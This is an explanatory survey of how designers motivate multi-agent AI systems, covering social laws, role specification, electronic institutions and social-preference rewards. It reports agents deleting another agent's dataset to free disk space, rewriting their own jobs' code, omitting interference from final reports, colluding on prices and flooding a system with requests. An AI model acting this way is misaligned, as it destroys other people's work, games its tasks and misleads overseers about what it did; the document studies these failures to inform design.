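# Motivating AI agents to cooperate or compete: programmed roles and motives versus norms that emerge

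## The design choice and the ideas it rests on

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that each observe, decide and act, and that affect one another because they share a task or resources. The designer must decide what motivates each program to help, bargain with or oppose the others. Some designers directly program roles, rules or a concern for the other programs. Others give the programs simple drives and let habits and rules form through repeated interaction.

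The running example here is a server shared by four coding agents, one for each member of a team. One agent compiles a program, another runs tests, a third downloads a dataset and the last trains a small model. Memory, processor time and disk space are all short. Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolSched* that an agent in this position is by default unaware of the others and may keep retrying a command that fails for lack of memory, which makes the shortage worse. They started 75 command-line tasks at once on a machine with 4 GB of memory and no coordination, and 11 failed.

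Agents can also harm each other directly. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to install a package, finds the disk full and empties the Downloads folder, where another agent had just finished downloading a large dataset. They tested 17 language models in 268 staged conflicts over resources already in use. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task but the task already under way failed. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

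Nobody had told these agents to harm one another. A hard quota would help the four on the server share it well. A reason to want the neighbour's job to finish might also help, as might a history of favours and grudges or a booking system with penalties. These answers address different parts of the problem, and distinguishing them requires some terms.

### Agents, motives and rules

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve certain goals. The test-runner on the server fits this definition because it reads files and picks a command, with the goal of getting the test suite to pass. If a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks the command, the test-runner is an LLM agent.

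A reward is the numerical score a training procedure gives to behaviour, such as one point per finished job. An agent's motive is whatever its behaviour is directed at, whether that comes from a reward, a drive, earlier training or a line in the prompt. The two can differ, since an agent trained on that reward may aim to finish jobs or only to have them counted as finished. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed some agents on a shared computing cluster rewriting the code of their own jobs, so that the jobs no longer ran as specified.

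A role is a position with tasks, duties and permissions. For example, one agent might plan the day's jobs and have permission to cancel any of them, while the other three run the jobs it assigns.

Conventions don't need a planner. If every agent lists its jobs in a file called queue.txt, a newcomer will do the same, since nobody looks anywhere else. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call conventions self-enforcing and give the side of the road people drive on as an example. A norm also involves a belief about what agents ought to do. Suppose the agents expect one another to leave long jobs until night. An agent would still benefit from starting one at noon, so the expectation has to be enforced, and an agent that ignores it might lose its next turn. Losing the turn is a sanction, which is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for breaking a norm.

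An institution is a lasting set of rules with some way to apply them, such as a booking calendar with a scheduler that enforces it and a complaints procedure. Dafoe and colleagues also count conventions and norms as institutions. Diau (2025), in *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, separates norms, which are soft expectations that change with behaviour, from institutional rules, which are fixed constraints in the environment. Diau's distinction suits designers because they can quickly install rules but cannot install expectations.

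Order is emergent when it arises from the interaction between agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a system's behaviour emergent when nobody can deduce it from the individual components. To check for this in practice, one can search the prompts and the environment for the pattern. If the agents run short jobs first because their prompts contain that rule, the order in the queue is not emergent.

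### Why sharing is hard

The standard model of the difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with no binding agreement between them. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses the familiar payoffs, here with agent A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
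|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

On the server, cooperating could mean asking only for the memory a job needs, and defecting could mean grabbing as much as possible. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by grabbing. Grabbing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both grab and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition: an agent's payoff must be highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. An agent that understands all this still scores more by grabbing. *You Only Align Once* (2026) sets up a similar conflict over hardware. Two engineering teams share 80 GB of graphics-processor memory, either can request 60 GB or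 more, and contention can crash the servers.

Repeating the game can remove the incentive to defect. Let *w* be the chance of another round, and suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating does at least as well when *w* is at least one half. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a model and a computer tournament to argue that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because if both agents always defect, neither gains by changing alone. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at Anthropic, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy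 and defected at the same time.

Many real dilemmas involve more than two parties and a resource that regrows. For example, four agents might fish a lake that holds at most 80 fish, where the fish they leave double overnight up to that limit. If each agent takes 10, 40 remain and the lake is full again by morning. If one agent takes 20 instead, 30 remain and the lake recovers only to 60. To refill it, the four must catch 20 fish the next day instead of 40, or 5 fewer each. The greedy agent has gained 10 fish and lost 5, while the other three have lost 15 between them. Each agent has the same incentive to take 20, but if all four do, the lake is empty for good. Overusing server memory does less lasting harm, because it causes a crash or a slow afternoon and the memory comes back when a job ends.

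A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive setting, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, when agents share a server, none gains if it crashes, but each would like more of its memory. Dafoe and colleagues consider pure conflict rare in the world, although much of the best-known multi-agent research, on chess, Go and two-player poker, studied it.

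### Four things a designer can fix

A designer can take hold of the problem at four points, and each has grown into a position with its own defenders.

One approach fixes agents' roles and permitted actions and relies as little as possible on their motives. *HiveMind* (2026) applies such controls from operating systems to coding agents, including limits on how many run at once, a resource budget for each and priorities between them. Zou and colleagues compared two versions on their 75 tasks. When they reserved each task's peak demand in advance, every task finished, but the set took 6,837 seconds. Their scheduler instead has agents estimate what each command needs and holds the command until there is room. It completed all 75 tasks in 3,254 seconds, slightly faster than an uncontrolled run in which 11 failed. To an agent, the delay looks like a slow command, and the agents shared the machine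 well without any motive to share.

Other designers work on the reward. An agent rewarded for its own finished jobs plus some fraction of its neighbours' has a social preference, and subtracting that fraction instead would make it a rival. This approach appeals because nobody has to foresee every clash over disk space. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI predicted a shift in this general direction, from set-ups that rely on elaborate prompts to cooperation trained into the models.

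In the most minimal approach, designers program only primitive drives, meaning low-level motives that mention no norm or role. One example is keeping an energy store near a set level; on the server, another might be keeping one's own backlog short. Designers hope that social order will develop from these drives, together with the agents' abilities and starting conditions. Diau's proposal is similar but starts with more than a bare drive. Its agents tell partners apart, remember past dealings and give less to partners who give little back. This behaviour should lead to shared expectations, and then to institutions. The 2025 paper leaves the simulations to future work. One weakness is that the institutions in the last stage of the planned implementation are fixed rules that a designer would have to supply, rather than rules that evolve from the agents' behaviour.

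A designer can also leave the agents as they are and build systems around them, such as a public record of broken promises or contracts that a program enforces. Another example is an auction for computing time, like the one that Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) set up in *SCARCE* for coding agents on a shared machine. Unlike a quota, which fixes how much each agent gets, an auction fixes only how the agents will decide this, so roles and norms stay open. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the main argument for this approach, which is that when agents from different providers meet on a platform, its designer may have little control over their objectives.

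Real systems combine these. On the cluster that Cassel and colleagues studied, file and queue permissions blocked all 153 attempts by one agent to cancel or alter another's jobs. But an agent with a full queue was free to decide whether to give up a slot to an agent that had none.

### Controllability and robustness

The positions disagree most about two standards, controllability and robustness. Controllability is how well designers can predict, check and correct what the agents do. Robustness is how well cooperation survives defectors, newcomers, failures and changed conditions.

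*ClashBench* suggests that instructions can be a weak way to control agents. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, deliberate interference fell only from 57.1% of runs to 49.9%. Ignorance of the conflict explains little of the interference, because without that sentence, agents that explicitly recognised the conflict still interfered 68.5% of the time. Knowing the model was also not enough to predict whether an agent would interfere. The researchers ran the same models on the same conflicts through two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and in 17.9% of the comparisons the agent interfered with the other task in one run but not the other. Checking what agents had done was hard too, because in 31.9% of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict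 nor the intervention.

Robustness is harder to achieve when the agents are copies of one model, because they probably share the same flaws. They may also make the same choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. Four copies of the model on the server may similarly start their heaviest jobs in the same minute.

The two standards can also conflict. In a pricing game, Anthropic told each agent to maximise its own profit and gave the agents a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without any direct channel, they matched prices to the penny through the public listings. This kind of cooperation is very robust, and a designer who wanted competition would have trouble getting rid of it.

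### Language models arrive with dispositions

In older experiments with learning agents, training usually started from near-random behaviour, so the reward explained most of what the agents went on to do. An LLM agent has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, then trained further by the company that made it. Anthropic's researchers think that models have acquired the content of human norms, but not necessarily the disposition that goes with them. This earlier training especially complicates the seed approach. An agent given only a drive to shorten its backlog has still been trained on many descriptions of queues, rotas and apologies, so if such agents form an orderly queue, the drive may explain little of it.

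The dispositions differ between models. Anthropic had three copies of one model translate the same program into three different languages, with each copy at first unaware of the others. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Cassel and colleagues gave an agent six jobs and just enough computing time to run them, then introduced a second agent that could run nothing unless the first gave way. Nobody told either agent to share or compete. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up 16.4% of its jobs on average and Grok 4.3 gave up 33.9%, with three other models in between. How readily a model gave way also depended on the setup. In a variant where a quarter of the first agent's capacity would clear the second's whole backlog, Gemini gave something in 86% of sessions, while Claude Opus 4.8 held back, giving in only 36%. The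 figures don't show why an agent gave way, and its reasons may have had nothing to do with the other's welfare.

Some of these dispositions would surprise the person who deploys the agent. In another variant, two agents ran purchasing desks on one budget, and Opus held all the money. It shared with a GPT-5.5 agent labeled Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, and with an Opus 4.8 agent labeled GPT-5.5 in 15%. Opus seldom mentioned the other agent's identity when it justified its decisions.

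## The case for fixing roles and rules in advance

A designer who fixes roles and rules in advance doesn't need to know why one model gives up its computing time and another keeps it. The argument is that a designer who knows the task can work out where the agents will get in each other's way, then assign roles and forbid harmful actions before anything runs. On the shared server, this could mean one agent that schedules jobs, three that run them, and a rule that no agent deletes a file it didn't create. The agents would spend less time negotiating, and people could check the rules before trusting the system with real work.

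### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) is the classic statement of this view. One of its examples is a project to fill a building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer could instead write all the code and plan for every encounter, but might have to revise it whenever a robot joined or left. At the other extreme, each programmer could ignore the others and leave the robots to negotiate, or to call a central controller, whenever two were about to collide, but the controller might get more requests than it could handle.

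Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle option called a social law, a set of restrictions on what agents may do, such as a rule to keep to the right of the path. Every programmer obeys the law and can assume that the others do too. Keeping right prevents head-on collisions without any messages between robots, and each programmer still decides where their robot goes.

A social law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition under which it is forbidden. The designer also lists the states that agents may need to move between, such as having a package installed or not. A law is useful if, for any two of these states, an agent has a permitted plan that is sure to take it from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can be too loose to stop another agent from wrecking the plan, or so strict that no permitted plan remains. On the server, a ban on deleting other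 agents' files is useful if each agent has enough disk space of its own. A ban on deleting anything is not useful, because an agent whose space was full could never install its package.

### Robots on a grid

To show that useful laws exist, Shoham and Tennenholtz designed some for robots on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. From time to time, a robot receives a target square to visit.

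If the robots can't sense one another, the law can send them all round one loop. They go up the rightmost column, left along the top row and then back and forth along the remaining rows until they reach the bottom and start again. Every robot moves at every step, so none can catch up with another. However, the robots have nothing left to decide, and their trips can be long. On a grid with 100 rows and 100 columns, the loop covers all 10,000 squares, so a robot whose target is the square just behind it needs 9,999 steps to get there.

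A more flexible law requires robots that can detect others on neighbouring squares. Under this law, the grid has a network of one-way streets that alternate in direction. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before leaving the streets for the block that contains its target.

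Inside a block, the law keeps robots apart by staggering their departures. Each robot waits for a set time, then takes a shortest route from the same starting corner to the diagonally opposite one, choosing a route that passes through its target. Every step brings it one square closer to the far corner, so a robot that left earlier is always closer than one that left later, and the two can't be on the same square.

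Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the street law prevents all collisions. They also proved that if there are few robots for the size of the grid, a robot that would need *t* steps on an empty grid can finish in about *t* + 2*n*. On a large grid, a trip as long as one side therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Long trips use almost no extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. When there are nearly as many robots as rows, the designer can apply the corner-to-corner rule to the whole grid. A robot can then reach a target in 4*n* steps, or 400 on the grid with 100 rows.

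### Why finding a law is hard

It took human ingenuity to find these traffic laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz also showed that the general problem of computing a useful law from a description of the agents is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed law, but no known algorithm quickly finds one in every case. Such an algorithm would also quickly solve many other hard problems.

Finding a law is hard because prohibitions interact. Forbidding one action can make another reliable, but it can also remove a step that some plan needs. Forty possible prohibitions, each in force or not, give about a trillion combinations. The proof uses this interaction to translate a standard logic puzzle into a search for a law. The puzzle is to set many statements to true or false so that every condition on a list holds.

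This result is less serious in practice than it may seem, because the designer only has to solve the problem once, before the agents run. The problem also becomes much easier if an agent's state splits into a few parts, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each part. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that under precise versions of these conditions, the time needed to solve it grows only as a fixed power of the number of states.

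### Specifying a role

Their model applies the same law to every agent, but most teams divide the work. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, treated a system of agents as an organisation with roles like those in a company. They later named the method in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*. A Gaia role has responsibilities, permissions and protocols. The responsibilities include liveness conditions, which state what the agent must bring about, and safety conditions, which state what must always be true. The table compares Gaia's example of a role that keeps an office coffee pot full with a possible test-runner on the server.

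| | Coffee-filler | Test-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | Fill the pot, tell the workers, check the stock, wait until the pot is empty, repeat | Take the latest code, run the tests, report failures, repeat |
| Safety | The coffee stock never runs out | Memory use stays below a cap |
| Permissions | Read which machine to fill and whether it is empty; change the stock level | Read the code; write to one results folder |
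| Protocols | Fill, inform workers, check stock, await empty | Request memory, report results |

Each protocol specifies who starts an exchange, who responds, and what information goes in and comes out. Wooldridge and colleagues intended the method for systems of fewer than 100 agents that serve one overall measure of quality, and excluded systems with true conflict. According to APICe's *Gaia*, the original version was designed on the assumption that agents were benevolent and ready to collaborate, while an extended version is better suited to open systems.

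*A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) introduces MOISE+, which separates a team's structure from its plans so that a designer can rewrite a plan without redefining the roles. In the paper's soccer example, the structural part lists positions such as goalkeeper and attacker, how many agents may fill each, and who has authority over whom. The functional part breaks scoring a goal into steps, such as getting the ball to midfield and passing it to an attacker, and groups these steps into missions. The deontic part states which roles may or must take on which missions. For example, the goalkeeper is allowed to launch the attack, and once it does, the attackers must join in.

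Writing down an obligation doesn't ensure that an agent will fulfil it. Hübner and colleagues treated agents as autonomous and did not address whether they would follow the organisation's norms.

### Rules that agents can and cannot break

In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues distinguish two ways to make such norms effective. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as with the file permissions that stopped agents from cancelling each other's jobs on the cluster. Enforcement leaves violations possible but detects and responds to them, for instance by taking away the next turn of an agent that starts a long job at noon.

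Electronic institutions apply both ideas to agents that the designer doesn't control. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software for markets and similar settings where anyone's agent may take part, even a self-interested or fraudulent one. Each agent communicates only with a governor, a program that passes its messages on for checking and delivery. In a test market, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for zero units at 18 euros. The software rejected the bid, and the governor notified BIGWire. Governors also track obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor can record a duty to pay and delete it once the buyer has paid.

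Criado and colleagues give two reasons not to regiment everything. Nobody can control every action in an open system, and some violations help the organisation. On the server, for example, an agent might break the rules by deleting another's runaway log file before it fills the disk. One compromise is to regiment the rules that protect the system itself and penalise breaches of the rest. *Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) describes a MOISE+ platform that uses both regimentation and enforcement.

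### Roles written into prompts

Designers can give a language model its role in ordinary English. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer. Each has a name, a goal, constraints and tools suited to its role, such as web search for the product manager and code execution for the engineer.

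These agents hand over documents in fixed formats instead of chatting. The product manager turns a user's request into a requirements document. The architect uses it to specify files and interfaces, the project manager divides up the work, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests. All documents go into a shared pool. Each agent follows the ones relevant to its role and starts only when it has everything it needs. Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid idle chatter between agents and the distortion that builds up when people pass a message along by word of mouth.

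In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the conversation but fixed its order. The work moves from design to coding to testing, with each phase split into smaller tasks. For each task, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out until they agree on a solution. Only solutions pass to the next phase, so agents don't have to read the entire history. The prompts describe the task, the two roles, the available tools, when to stop and what behaviour to avoid.

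By 2026, designers still wrote roles into prompts, but common tools no longer tied those roles to one fixed simulated company. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes a general platform on which users define their own agents and workflows. OpenBMB released the platform in January 2026 and now labels the original simulated software company "legacy".

In Claude Code, a coding tool, the main model can delegate work to subagents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends defining one when a user keeps creating the same kind of worker with the same instructions. The definition contains a description, a prompt and, optionally, a list of allowed tools. The main model reads the descriptions and decides when to delegate, so the designer fixes the role but not the sequence of work. Anthropic's example test-runner can run shell commands, read files and search them. Shell commands can also delete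 files, so this short list permits much more than running tests. If the designer omits the list, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents.

### Verification and accountability

Suppose the shared server has 64 GB of memory and the designer caps each of the four agents at 16 GB. The cap is precise enough for a program to apply. The designer can also check before the agents run that they won't exceed the server's memory as long as they all obey it, because four times 16 is 64.

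Arithmetic alone is not enough to check larger systems. A model checker is a program that determines whether a formal model of a system has a stated property. *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) shows that existing model checkers can test whether a social law achieves its objective, but that finding out whether any suitable law exists is NP-complete in the paper's framework.

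Once the agents are running, a monitor only has to compare each request with the cap. This check works regardless of what motivates the agent, which is useful when two AI models behave very differently in the same situation. If the server runs out of memory anyway, either an agent exceeded its cap or the designer's model of the system was wrong, perhaps because it left out the operating system's memory use. The team then knows whether to correct the agent or the designer's model.

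Roles also help with accountability. CSIRO's *Role-based Cooperation* describes a design in which a planner breaks up the task, an assigner distributes the parts and workers complete them. Because each agent has clear responsibilities, people can trace a failure to the agent responsible, and another agent with the same role can replace one that stops responding. The drawback is that the agents have to communicate more.

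A badly chosen rule can leave nobody to hold accountable. With a cap of 20 GB, the four agents could crash the server without any of them breaking the rule. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) calls a law gap-free if at least one agent bears responsibility whenever an undesirable outcome occurs. The paper proves that minimising such a law is NP-hard, even if the agents all act just once and at the same time.

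The argument depends on how well the designer's model matches the world. A robot on the grid can only move in four directions or stay put, so a designer can consider every case. But an agent with shell access can take a practically unlimited number of actions, and a proof that covers only memory doesn't prevent it from filling the disk.

### Objections and replies

Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged that designers sometimes can't work out a law in advance, because they don't know what the agents will be like or because the agents change over time. The usual response is to forbid as little as possible. A rule to keep right, for example, works wherever a robot is going, and a new robot can join without anyone reprogramming the others. In *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), Fitoussi and Tennenholtz looked for useful laws with the fewest constraints, which give agents the most freedom to adapt when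 their goals or abilities change. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (2000), they also considered simplicity.

This reply works better for new goals than for new kinds of conflict. If someone adds a graphics card to the server, a law about memory doesn't cover who may use the card. Someone has to write another rule, or the agents need a way to revise rules while they run. Detailed workflows are especially narrow. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) notes that MetaGPT's protocols suit a specific type of task, and ChatDev's developers had to replace their fixed company of agents to support work beyond software.

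Another objection is that outside agents may ignore the rules. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the theory of social laws assumes obedience, although agents from different designers might find some laws irrational to follow. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* explains that an agent might do better by breaking a law even if everyone else obeys it. This is a problem for the memory cap, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but much less so for keeping right, since a robot that drives into oncoming traffic also harms itself. Designers can therefore prefer laws that agents have their own reasons to follow, and regiment the others.

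Regimentation can control only actions that pass through the institution. Criado and colleagues illustrate this with mWater, an electronic market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. The government requires users to register a transfer within 15 days, but a local rule leaves it to the buyer and seller to start the registration. If they don't, the breach can't be detected within the market until a conflict arises. Criado and colleagues therefore proposed a grievance procedure that lets affected users bring such cases into the institution.

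Finally, an agent may be assigned a role but not carry out its duties. Qian and colleagues found that when two agents simply exchanged replies, they could swap roles, repeat instructions or give fake replies. In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewing code overlooked errors. Hassan Nejad (2026), in *Towards an Ontology of Normative Role Design for LLM interactions*, analysed 93 role set-ups from 38 studies. Most role designs spelled out only part of what the agent must, may and must not do, and nearly half of the set-ups had failure modes. Incomplete prompts make it harder to say what an agent failed to do, though they may not have caused those failures.

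Defenders of fixed roles reply that designers should tie duties to results that a program can check. Hong and colleagues had the engineer agent run its code against tests and try again up to three times, which raised the score on one coding benchmark by 5.4 percentage points. Designers can also withhold tools. For example, a code reviewer that can only read files can't rewrite the program it reviews.

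These measures work better for Gaia's safety conditions than for its liveness conditions. Withholding a tool can stop a reviewer from changing the code, but it can't make the reviewer read the code carefully. Tests help when the duty has a measurable result, but in MetaGPT the engineer writes the tests for its own code, so a misunderstanding of the requirements can affect both the code and the tests.

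## The case for building cooperation or competition into the reward

A code reviewer has a reason to read carefully if its reward depends on whether the code works. Designers who set agents' motives this way can let the agents learn how to act on them, instead of writing a rule for each situation. If someone adds a graphics card to a shared server, an agent rewarded partly for its neighbours' finished jobs has a reason to share the card, because hogging it would lower its own reward.

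A social preference can also be easy to inspect, because it may be a single number in a formula. In a simple game, anyone can work out how large that number has to be to produce the intended behavior.

### Valuing the other agent's payoff

The simplest social preference is altruism, in which an agent's reward is its own payoff plus *w* times the other agent's. A selfish agent has a *w* of 0, and an agent with a *w* of 1 values both payoffs equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agent A's reward becomes:

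| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| A defects | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, so *w* must exceed 2/3. If B defects, A does better by cooperating when 5*w* is more than 1 + *w*, so *w* must exceed 1/4. Cooperation is therefore A's best choice whatever B does if *w* exceeds 2/3.

With less altruism, when *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, A does best by doing the opposite of B. Two agents with a *w* of 1/2 would each give way if the other grabbed the memory, and grab it if the other gave way. Defecting is no longer always their best choice, but they still have to settle which of them gives way.

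The same formula describes a purely competitive motive when *w* is −1. A's reward is then its own payoff minus the other agent's. Defecting alone is worth 5 and cooperating alone is worth −5. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, even though the first gives each agent 3 points and the second gives only 1. A therefore always defects. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses the psychological term for this, a competitive orientation. This motive might suit an agent whose job is to find flaws in another agent's code.

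Agents can get the effect of altruism by trading shares in their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains the best choice. In the game above, an agent that keeps a share *s* and gives away the rest gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5*s* from defecting against a cooperator, so each agent must keep less than 60%. This is equivalent to a *w* above 2/3.

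### Disliking unequal outcomes

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different preference, called inequity aversion. An agent values its own payoff but dislikes being behind others, and may also dislike being ahead. For agent *i* in a group of *N*, with payoffs *r*, the formula is:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind each of the other agents *j*, and the second adds up how far it is ahead. The numbers α and β set how much each kind of gap matters.

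With two agents, defecting against a cooperator now gives 5 − 5β, because the defector is 5 points ahead. Mutual cooperation still gives 3, since there is no gap, so cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator when β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −5α and defecting gives 1, so defecting is better as long as α isn't negative, however strongly the agent dislikes inequality.

The two preferences therefore fail in different ways. An altruist with a *w* of 0.7 goes on cooperating with a partner that always defects, because each round it gets a reward of 3.5 for cooperating and would get only 1.7 for defecting. Its actual payoff is 0, while the partner's is 5. An agent with a β of 0.5 would limit its losses by defecting too. But it cooperates only if others do, so two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection.

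### From formulas to learning agents

These calculations assume that the agents know what each choice will bring. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave Fehr and Schmidt's preference to agents that had to learn this by trial and error. Groups of five played two grid games in which each apple was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a separate field, so an agent has to leave the field to clean the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is picked bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

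Agents rarely pick apples at the same instant, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older apples count for less. They got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. This β isn't comparable to 0.4, because a running total penalises an agent for the same apple over many steps.

In Cleanup, when all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning produces apples for the others, so it quickly reduces an agent's lead. Disliking being behind didn't help, since penalizing an agent for staying in the field does little to teach it to clean.

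Harvest gave the opposite result. The dislike of being ahead helped only slightly, but a single agent that disliked being behind could make the whole group's harvest sustainable by fining the others when they took too much. This cooperation was wasteful, because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines.

Both preferences seem to work partly by giving agents an early warning. When agents pick a patch bare, the inequality appears immediately, but the group loses apples much later. Learning agents are bad at connecting a loss with something they did long before. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequality, the benefit disappeared.

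Inequity aversion requires agents to see each other's rewards, which may be private. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tried a motive that depends only on actions, giving agents a bonus for influencing what other agents did.

The bonus depends on the difference between two forecasts of a neighbour's next move. One is based on what the agent has just done, and the other averages over everything it might have done. Suppose the neighbour heads for the apples 90% of the time if the agent moves and 10% if it stands still, and the agent is equally likely to do either. The average forecast is 50%, so either action changes the forecast by 40 percentage points and earns a bonus. If the neighbour heads for the apples half the time whatever the agent does, the two forecasts are the same and the bonus is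 zero.

In one run of Cleanup, an agent with this bonus learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its neighbours couldn't see as far in that direction, so its movements became a signal that apples had grown. Nobody had programmed a signal. Jaques and colleagues compared the final collective rewards in the two games:

| What the agents' reward included | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
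| Own points only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, estimated with each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence bonus did better than selfish agents, but none did better than inequity aversion in both games. A designer who chose a motive based on one game could easily have chosen the wrong motive for the other.

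The influence bonus can also lead an agent to help another without taking its welfare into account. In a further test, one agent could either eat apples or free another agent from a box. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence bonus did so in 88% of runs. Opening it earned them the bonus because a freed agent behaves very differently from a trapped one. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They considered this less likely when the influence came through messages, because a listener trained only on its own points can ignore any message that doesn't help it.

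### How much concern, and in which agents

Jaques and colleagues also tried plain altruism, rewarding each agent with its own points plus a multiple of everyone else's. The best multiple was 0.85 in both games. It raised the collective reward, but the agents shared it very unequally. In Cleanup, whenever a group scored more than 20 points in total, at least one agent scored zero or below.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether agents in a group should all have the same preference. They used social value orientation, a concept from psychology, and expressed it as an angle. The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent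 has a target angle and this reward:

*U* = own reward − *k* × |target angle − actual angle|

The number *k* sets how much the target matters. Unlike an altruist, an agent with a target of 45° loses reward when the others are ahead as well as when they are behind.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. Equality in this table runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same:

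| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the populations of pure altruists, most agents worked for the group and a few collected the rewards. Giving requires a recipient, so agents with identical preferences had to split into givers and takers. The mixed populations avoided much of this inequality. Overall, their median agent earned 27.8 in Harvest, compared with 15.8 in the uniform populations, and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 4.2.

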